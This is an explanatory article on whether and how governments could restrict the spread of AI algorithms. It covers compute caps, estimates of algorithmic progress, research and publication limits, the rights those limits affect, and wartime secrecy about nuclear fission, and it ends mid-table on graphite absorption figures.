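# Restricting knowledge of AI algorithms: research bans, publication limits and researchers' freedom of movement

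## Why knowledge of algorithms is harder to control than chips

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for carrying out a computation. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word covers a model's design, the method of training it, and the code behind both. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, which let developers reach a given ability with less computation, or a higher ability with the same computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Restricting knowledge of AI algorithms means using law or official pressure to slow that progress or keep its results from spreading. A government might forbid certain research, review papers before publication, limit whom researchers may teach or work for, or stop them from traveling.

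The United States has treated the design of nuclear weapons as secret since the 1940s, and in the 1970s it tried unsuccessfully to restrict access to an encryption algorithm. Similar controls are now being discussed for AI because limits on computing hardware become less effective as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous system by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A ban on training runs above a certain amount of computing would therefore have to keep lowering its limit, toward groups of chips too small for anyone to find. Barnett concludes that governments would likely need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He is not a neutral party, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the most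 advanced AI development.

Restrictions on knowledge of algorithms would reach much further into people's lives than rules about chips do, and it is far from clear that they would work. Both problems come from how algorithms differ from the other things an AI developer needs.

### The three inputs, and why governments start with compute

AI developers combine three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute." Data is the material a model learns from, and algorithms determine what the computer does with it. Compute carries out the operations, and engineers measure it either as a total number of operations (FLOP) or as the speed of the hardware (FLOP per second). Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count the skill of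 the people who do this work, or "talent," as a secondary input, though it can matter a great deal. They point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, contributed a new idea while using about as much data and compute as other researchers already had.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute suits regulation better than the other inputs.

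A large cluster of AI chips is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a large power connection.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Two users also cannot run different work on the same capacity at the same time.

It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs.

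The most advanced AI chips come through a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of them, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

None of the four properties holds perfectly for chips. Owners can put data centers underground, and inspectors who find one still do not know what its chips are computing. Barnett, writing two years after Sastry and colleagues, still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated, but he worries about smuggled chips that leave no paper trail. Even so, chips differ widely from the other inputs, which Sastry and colleagues rate as follows.

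| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of a group that set out to argue for governing compute, and they are not based on measurements. The ratings for algorithms are easier to assess using a real algorithm as an example.

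### RMSNorm, an improvement that fits on one line

A neural network passes lists of numbers (vectors) through a long series of layers. If the numbers grow or shrink too much, training becomes unstable, so designers insert steps that bring them back to a standard size. For some years the usual choice was layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from each vector, so that the numbers center on zero, and then divides by their spread.

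Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the centering contributed little and that the rescaling did the real work. They dropped the centering. With a small constant that later definitions include, such as the one in *LEMON* (2023), their method reads:

yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here xᵢ is an input number and yᵢ is the corresponding output. The gain gᵢ is a scaling factor that the model learns during training, and ε is a constant, around 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.

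With both gains set to 1, RMSNorm takes the vector (3, 4), squares the numbers to get 9 and 16, and averages the squares to get 12.5. It then divides each original number by the square root of 12.5, about 3.536, which gives roughly (0.849, 1.131). Doubling the input to (6, 8) leaves the output unchanged. The purpose is to give the next layer numbers of a steady size, whatever the size of the input. LayerNorm needs an extra pass over the same vector because it first subtracts the average, 3.5, to get (−0.5, 0.5), then divides by the spread, 0.5, to get (−1, 1).

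Skipping that pass saves time at every normalization step of every layer. Zhang and Sennrich trained a Transformer to translate English into German and measured 231 seconds per thousand training steps with RMSNorm against 248 with LayerNorm, a saving of 6.9% with no loss of translation quality. The same model failed to train without any normalization. On an older type of network that matched images to captions, the saving reached 40.8%. (The 7% to 64% range they report includes a variant that uses only part of each vector.) *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) points out that RMSNorm does not hold the average in place, so the output can drift more from layer to layer.

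Two university researchers, in Edinburgh and Zurich, developed RMSNorm, and anyone who has done a little algebra can memorize its formula in a minute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, states that all modern large language models use it and names Llama, Mistral and Qwen. "All" is probably too strong, since outsiders cannot inspect the designs that companies keep secret, but the method is common in models with published designs.

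### Algorithms against the four properties

Much algorithmic research is hard to detect because it needs little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations used in two leading models with published designs, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing resources the original experiments required. His estimate for one innovation, RMSNorm, was 1.37 × 10²⁰ operations, on hardware with about 15% of the speed of a single H100. One H100 at its full rated speed would finish those experiments in about 38 hours. His figures exclude unpublished failed attempts, so the true effort was larger, but none of it would have shown up on a satellite image or an electricity bill. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses the same catalog and judges that the clusters behind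 about half of the innovations are "small enough to be effectively undetectable." Other innovations need far more hardware, and proving that a method works in a very large model requires a very large machine, which makes the work visible again.

It is also hard to keep a method from people once it is published. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem": after someone has downloaded a paper, anyone can copy and reshare it at almost no cost, even if the original host takes it down. Nor does one person's use of a formula prevent others from using it at the same time, as it would with a chip. Before publication, a company can keep a method to itself. Sastry and colleagues expected leading companies to do this more, and they contrasted OpenAI's open account of GPT-2 with its sparse account of GPT-4. But Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often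 small pieces of knowledge. A thief who wants a model's weights has to move an enormous file past the company's defenses, whereas an employee can simply memorize a method as small as RMSNorm.

Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms "medium" for quantifiability, and RMSNorm shows why. Its savings can be measured, but they depend on the setup in which it is used. Zhang and Sennrich tested it on one translation model in three software frameworks and found savings of 11%, 25% and 34%. This makes a limit on algorithmic improvement much harder to write into a rule than a limit on the number of chips. If the limit were 20%, the same method would be under it in one framework and over it in the other two.

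The evidence is most mixed on the fourth property, concentration. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog, 29 came from industry and 7 from universities. His table credits 22 to the United States alone and 6 to China, with the rest from Britain, Germany, Canada and Singapore or from two countries jointly. Barnett warns that the Chinese share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work and DeepSeek is one of his two sources. A few countries therefore dominate, and an agreement among them is conceivable, but there is no equivalent of ASML, a single supplier whose refusal would stop everyone else. A lead in methods can also disappear quickly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei, who heads the AI company, said that until recently only three to five companies, all of them American, could produce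 models that were among the most capable of their time. In his view, DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match their engineering innovations. Amodei sells a competing product and favors export controls on chips, so he has reasons to stress the threat, though they give him little reason to overpraise a rival's engineers.

The spread of algorithms is also harder to reverse than the spread of chips, a difference that the four properties do not capture. A government can confiscate chips or switch them off, but nobody can make a research community forget a technique, so a control on algorithms has to work before the knowledge spreads. Barnett's 2026 paper rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and losing track of existing hardware as "difficult" to reverse.

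### What the papers leave out

Part of what people at a leading laboratory know is tacit knowledge, which they gain by practice, find hard to write down, and usually pass from person to person. If everything useful about AI were as easy to write down as RMSNorm, a state that wanted to contain it could do little except censor publications.

In AI the clearest example is judging which small experiments will hold up in a large model. In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, two of Google's most senior researchers described how the company picks its methods. Most ideas fail. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, put the chance of success at around 2% for an idea that a brilliant researcher feels certain about. Dean described testing many ideas at perhaps a thousandth of full scale, trying the promising ones at medium scale, and then carrying the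 survivors into larger runs and the final recipe. This process stops working at the largest scale, because nobody can afford to repeat the largest run. Shazeer said that they then put capable people in a room to stare at the results until they understand why something is or is not working.

Small tests can mislead because some methods help more or less as scale increases. Scher cites 2025 research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found this for several of the most consequential innovations. A method that looks useless on one chip may help a great deal on ten thousand, and the reverse also happens. Someone who has watched many such runs develops a feel for how results change with scale. A reader of the published papers mostly sees the ideas that worked, as Barnett concedes about his own catalog, and so gets little practice in telling them apart from the many that failed.

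The two sorts of knowledge therefore spread differently. A formula spreads through publication, which makes it available to everyone at once, without the author having to meet the people who use it. Judgment spreads when the person who has it changes jobs, takes on students, or spends a few months in another laboratory, because others have to work alongside her on real problems to learn it. A state concerned about formulas will look at journals and code repositories, while one concerned about judgment will look at employment contracts, visas and passports.

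The division between tacit and published knowledge is not clean, because companies hold plenty of knowledge that they could easily write down but have chosen not to publish. This knowledge also moves with people. An engineer who changes employers brings both her judgment and whatever formulas she remembers. It is also uncertain how much tacit knowledge protects whoever has it. A capable team with enough chips can presumably run its own experiments and develop its own judgment, so a ban on hiring foreign experts would mainly delay it. Amodei's remarks about DeepSeek are consistent with this.

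### Where a state can act, and which freedoms it meets

A government could intervene at several points as knowledge of algorithms spreads. Three international documents state most of the freedoms that such intervention could restrict. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR, 1948) does not have the force of a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR, 1966) bind the states that have ratified them.

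| Point of control | What a state might do | Freedoms most directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Forbid certain experiments, or require a permit | Scientific research (ICESCR, Article 15) |
| Publication | Review papers and code, or block their release | Expression (UDHR and ICCPR, Article 19) |
| Teaching | Close courses, or bar some students from them | Expression; scientific research; education (ICESCR, Article 13) |
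| Employment | Vet foreign staff, or limit changes of employer | Freely chosen work (ICESCR, Article 6) |
| Travel | Withhold passports or exit permits, or refuse visas | Leaving any country (UDHR, Article 13; ICCPR, Article 12) |
| Compute | Cap, license or monitor the use of chips | Privacy (ICCPR, Article 17); scientific research, indirectly |

Under Article 19 of the ICCPR, freedom of expression includes the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers," which on its face covers both publishing a technical paper and reading it in another country. In the United States, the First Amendment also protects speech. Freedom of science has a weaker legal basis. Article 15 of the ICESCR commits states to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research" but does not specify how much freedom that is. Neither right is absolute. The ICCPR,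 for example, lets states restrict expression by law when necessary for national security.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) gives people the right to leave any country, including their own, and a state may limit that right only on certain grounds. But it protects the right to enter only one's own country, so a Chinese researcher may be free to leave China and still have no right to an American visa. It is therefore legally far easier for a government that wants to control where expertise goes to keep foreigners out than to keep its own researchers in. Sastry and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit any attempt to govern talent, but they list student and work visas among the exceptions, some of which they call contentious.

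These commitments also bind the two leading AI powers unevenly, because each has signed but never ratified one of the treaties and so is not fully bound by it. For China that treaty is the ICCPR, which protects publishing and the right to leave a country. For the United States it is the ICESCR, which protects scientific research.

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it is published, as opposed to punishing it afterwards. If a law makes it a crime to reveal a certain method, an author can still publish and argue at trial that the law was wrong, while the public reads the paper and makes up its own mind. Under a permit requirement, an official decides in private, and a refusal means that hardly anyone learns what the paper contained. American courts are therefore much more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties after publication.

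Algorithms are easy to copy once published. Punishing someone for publishing a formula like RMSNorm might deter the next author, but it would do nothing about the thousands of people who already had the formula. To keep a method from spreading, a state has to act before publication. Scher includes such a measure in a list of 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research. Researchers whose permitted work is close to forbidden topics would have to submit their results to an international authority and could publish only after it had checked them, possibly using automated classifiers for much of the screening.

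## Limits on computing power: would they slow algorithmic research?

Chips are far easier to find and count than ideas, so a government could leave researchers alone and control only computing power. Anyone could study, publish and teach any method. The law would forbid only training runs above a certain number of operations, or clusters of chips above a certain size. This would restrict liberty much less than censoring papers or withholding passports, and if it worked there would be little reason to consider either.

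Some laws already contain such numbers, but they use them to decide which developers have extra duties rather than to cap computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). An American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

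Better algorithms weaken a cap on computing power. But researchers find them by running experiments on computers, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress. A government can leave algorithmic research unrestricted only if the cap slows that progress enough, or if it needs the cap for only a short time.

### How quickly a ceiling loses its force

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the standard estimate of algorithmic progress in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They began with a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

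L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the error, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a model from 2023 is treated as larger and trained on more text than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. They fitted the modified equation to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

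Their figure covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason before answering. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the figure with two others of about the same size, but one of those comes from the price of running models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

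*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher estimates. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten standard tests. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average using his own weights for the levels gave a factor of roughly 60. His overall guess for the coming year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

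Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher on tests. That is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers.

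The method is fragile. For individual score levels, Scher's lines fell by a factor of between 2 and almost 30,000 a year, and the lowest figure is based on two models. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and part of reasoning models' scores comes from extra computing during use, which a count of training operations leaves out.

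Ho and Scher also measured different things. Scher measured "catch-up," meaning how little computing power others need to reproduce an ability that somebody already has. Catch-up includes distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Catch-up is the right measure if a dangerous model already exists. But if a cap takes effect before anyone has trained such a model, there will be no stronger model to learn from, so a factor of 60 is probably too high.

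Several estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a factor of about 6 a year by its main method. Anson Ho, who worked on that paper and on the 2024 one, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and he called the evidence "pretty shoddy." At the low end, Patel and Han trained small models for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) and found a factor of 1.57 a year between 2019 and 2025.

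How long a cap works depends heavily on which of these rates is right. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, and the law sets the cap at 10²⁴. The cap stops working once better methods have cut the compute needed tenfold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, that takes log 10 / log r years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10²⁵ run fits under 10²⁴ |
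|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (small models) | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 9 months |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60× | 7 months |

Barnett's claim that governments would need research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months therefore depends on the faster estimates of algorithmic progress. At a factor of 3, a cap on computing power alone would hold AI back for about two years, which might be long enough for a government that only wants time to prepare.

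A limit on hardware would not stay effective much longer. Eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year at full rated speed, though real training runs are slower. At full speed, methods would have to improve only fortyfold for eight chips to do the work of a 10²⁵-operation run in a year. That would take about 3.4 years if methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, and 11 months if they improved by a factor of 60.

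### What researchers have needed so far

All of these times hold only if algorithmic research continues at its old speed under the cap. Barnett's 2025 catalog of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 tests that assumption most directly, because it shows how much computing power past researchers used.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He calculated the speed of the hardware from the number and type of chips. In a few cases, the researchers gave him figures privately. His total for the Transformer, for example, was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

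Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations that a researcher or company may use, perhaps through a monthly budget that a cloud provider or a counter on the chip enforces. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips they may own and use. He found that a FLOP cap at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress," and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries either.

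Nine innovations, a quarter of the catalog, needed a negligible number of operations. Most of them do the same calculation faster. The mathematics guaranteed the same answer, so their inventors could show the gain in speed with a short trial and did not have to train a whole model. Some of those trials needed many chips, though. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory among chips, used hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s. A hardware cap of eight H100s would have stopped it, even though a FLOP cap would have allowed it. Imposing both caps would therefore block more research than imposing either one alone.

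A moderate cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs, as in the example above, would not have stopped the published experiments behind any of the 36 innovations in the catalog. None of the innovations used that much computing power in total. The most any used was 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, for a method that trains a model to predict several words at once.

Very tight caps look more effective when the innovations' dates are taken into account. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and all eight innovations dated 2024 used more than that. The half that a GPT-2 cap would have allowed are mostly older. Across the catalog, leaving out innovations with negligible FLOP, Barnett found that the operations used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware speed by a factor of 2.14. Chips' computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so lower prices alone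 do not explain the increase.

If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s and, unless it uses negligible FLOP, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train their leading models in 2025. On this projection, a fixed cap that would once have left research unaffected would start to restrict it within a few years.

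The hardware result is less certain than the FLOP result because Barnett could not find hardware figures for 13 of the 36 innovations. About 14 of the other 23 fit within the limit of eight H100s. Most of the 13 are among the innovations that used the most FLOP, and these probably ran on large clusters. If all 13 exceeded the limit, the share within it would drop from about 60% to about 40%.

Several gaps in the study make research appear to need less computing power than it does. Besides unpublished failures, Barnett left out much of the later work that showed a method still helped in a very large model. The study covers only the published work of closed companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scale. It also leaves out post-training. Post-training generally used far less compute than pre-training when Barnett wrote, but he expected that this might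 change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

A cap would also be weaker than it looks for other reasons. People who have plenty of computing power use it, so the amount they used is a poor guide to the minimum they needed. Under a cap they could run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner, or run the same chips for longer. Barnett adds that scarcity might push researchers toward methods that suit small machines. Those methods would do the most to help someone train a capable model under the cap.

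People already do algorithmic research within Barnett's hardware cap. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time on exactly eight H100s. Entrants change the design or the training procedure, and every record is fully documented. Gundlach warns that some entries exploit quirks of the benchmark, and that a contest at this size cannot reveal methods that help only in larger models.

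### Gains that appear only at scale

If the most valuable methods are of that kind, counting innovations is misleading, because a cap that blocked half of them might block nearly all of the benefit. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished compute-independent innovations, which help small models about as much as large ones, from compute-dependent innovations, which do little for a small model or make it worse, but become useful as computing increases. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of operations the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the number the new one needs.

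Sanderson and colleagues use the Transformer as their main example of compute dependence. On a test of English-to-French translation, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, an efficiency gain of about 23 times. A comparison with a larger Transformer showed a gain of about 50 times. The researchers also trained small language models. Three compute-independent methods (layer normalization, a way of encoding word order, and a faster way of running part of the Transformer) together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent methods they tested made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one.

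Josephson (2025), a member of the team that did this work, estimated in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That estimate is very rough, because the team's largest model had about 165 million weights and they classified many methods from the literature without testing them at several sizes.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran more thorough experiments. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and found that most gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the earlier LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a gain of a factor of only 7.9.

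They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the gap widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to meet a modest error target and 29 times as much to meet a stricter one. They extended their curves to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and combined them with some estimates from other research. This gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the Transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

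If this is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from running a few old inventions on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of growing models that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A cap that stopped computers from growing would stop the progress that comes from scale, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

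The argument depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the large figures appear. Anson Ho notes that AI systems improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Even if the extrapolation is sound, it supports a moderate cap less than it first appears to. A ceiling of 10²⁴ is more than 75 times higher than the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their gain of 3,360, so developers under that ceiling could still get almost all the benefit of the Transformer and of everything else in the study. A government would have to set the ceiling hundreds or thousands of times lower to deny them that benefit.

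Sanderson and colleagues call a method compute-dependent because of the scale at which it pays off, and they say that researchers may still discover such a method in small experiments. The Transformer is their strongest example, yet it is among the entries in Barnett's catalog that took the least compute to develop. Its inventors could still have built and published it under a tight cap on compute, but they would have had trouble learning how much it would eventually matter. A method that looked worse than its rivals at small scale might never have attracted attention.

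### Is computing power the bottleneck?

How much a cap on computing power would slow research depends on whether more researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is high, a laboratory that loses half its chips can recover by hiring more researchers. If it is close to zero, researchers and chips are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, and extra researchers without chips add almost nothing.

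In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies, and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, which would mean that a cap on compute slows research very little. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments in an alternative model, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, cutting the compute available for experiments would cut progress almost in proportion, and a government would have much less need to restrict research directly. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on companies' research computing and wages, and could not say which model is right.

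Work from 2026 has not settled whether limits on computing power would slow algorithmic research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with labor, data, and compute for training and running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves a full account to later research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. Nobody has measured the effect, but on that assumption, a cap that left researchers with a hundredth of their computing power would reduce the pace to a tenth.

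The disagreement also depends on what counts as a small experiment. Josephson reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show which compute-dependent ideas are promising. Both could be right about the present. If Josephson is right, a cap of eight H100s would hurt research badly, while a cap of several hundred might hardly affect it.

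DeepSeek is the closest thing to a real test of such limits, because export controls restricted its access to the best chips. The company reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of DeepSeek-V3. Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, for a Llama model that performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that hardware controls cannot stop progress, though they mention doubts about DeepSeek's figures. But DeepSeek was not working under a tight cap. According to Barnett's catalog, the experiments for one of its main innovations, a method that reduces the memory a model needs, took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 80 times the compute used to train GPT-2.

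### What a cap would leave for research limits to do

Suppose a government limits computing power but leaves research free. It starts with a cap of 10²⁴ operations and keeps lowering it to stay a factor of ten below the dangerous level. If methods improve threefold each year, the cap falls to the level of GPT-2 in a little under six years. If they improve tenfold, it takes less than three. By then the cap would take away most of the computing that researchers use. Judging by the innovations of 2024, this would severely restrict algorithmic research, and it might slow the improvements that kept forcing the cap down. The cap would also forbid nearly everyone from training a useful language model, however harmless its purpose.

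Limits on research could let the ceiling on computing power stay higher, but they would have to cover more than algorithms in the usual sense. Patel and Han compared openly published model designs with openly published collections of training text, year by year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of computation, the better text gave a gain of 12 and the better designs a gain of 3.7. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poorer material. A 10¹⁹ FLOP run takes one H100 less than three hours at full speed, so even Barnett's tightest caps would allow research on training text at this scale, as would a law that restricted research on model designs but not on data.

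Some options are milder than a ban. Barnett's 2025 paper says only that caps likely need to be combined with other measures, "such as legal frameworks." Caputo considers having regulators monitor data, algorithmic innovation and the computing power models use to answer. Regulators who knew of new methods early could adjust a cap before it stopped working. But they would depend on companies to tell them, because so much of the research is hard to detect.

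## Nuclear weapons research: information classified from the start

American secrecy about nuclear weapons is the best-known attempt to keep a branch of science from spreading. Physicists began it themselves in 1940, when they stopped publishing what they learned about nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus. Congress wrote secrecy into law in 1946, and the law covers even information that private citizens work out on their own. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but secrecy may not be the main reason, because a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

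### The physicists who stopped publishing

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. In 1933 he realized that if a particle such as a neutron could make a nucleus release two more, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, starting a chain reaction that would release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

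Szilard tried again in New York in 1939, after German chemists had split uranium. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to accept the majority's decision. Under the plan that Szilard and his friends drew up that March, physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

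Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Its members believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared losing money for work on nuclear power if others published first. They had also seen a mistaken news report that an American laboratory had already announced the key result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. According to Weart, the estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

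Szilard had more success in 1940. That February he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. At Columbia, the physicist George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The United States later used that element, plutonium, in the Nagasaki bomb.

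In June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection to fission published a paper on the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already writing to journal editors to propose that a committee review every paper on fission before publication. The committee would show sensitive papers only to a limited number of researchers and publish them later with their original dates. The government took no part and the United States was still at peace, but within a few weeks, according to Weart, the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission.

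Several conditions made this possible. The field was small, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Germany was overrunning France, which persuaded physicists who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier. The scheme also protected authors' claims to their discoveries. Szilard wanted to go further and pay young physicists who were not yet well known, because they lost the most by not publishing.

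### Did the silence slow Germany?

Historians have given most attention to the carbon measurement. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured high absorption in graphite. Germany turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of limits on AI, quotes a similar judgment from Arvin Quist's history of classification for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

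Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Physicists use millibarns to measure how readily a material absorbs neutrons, and a good moderator has a low value.

| Material and source of the figure | Absorption (millibarns) |
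|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Carbon, Fermi's withheld measurement, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe's estimate, 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Highest value at which a German reactor could work, as calculated in 1940 | 7.8 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.15 |
| Bothe's German graphite, corrected | 7.7 |
| Graphite for the first American reactor, corrected | 4.1 |

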